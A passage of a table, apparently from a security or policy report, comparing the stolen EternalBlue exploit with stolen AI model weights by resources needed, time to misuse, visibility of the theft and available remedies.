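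| EternalBlue | A finished program | An ordinary computer | 28 days from publication; unknown from the theft | Yes for WannaCry, no for quiet spying | Install Microsoft's correction |
| Weights of the example model | A finished model | Chips and a few engineers, or many for large-scale use | Estimated at 3 days to a year from the theft | Often not, unless the thief sells or publishes the model | No recall; owners can repair some of the likely targets |
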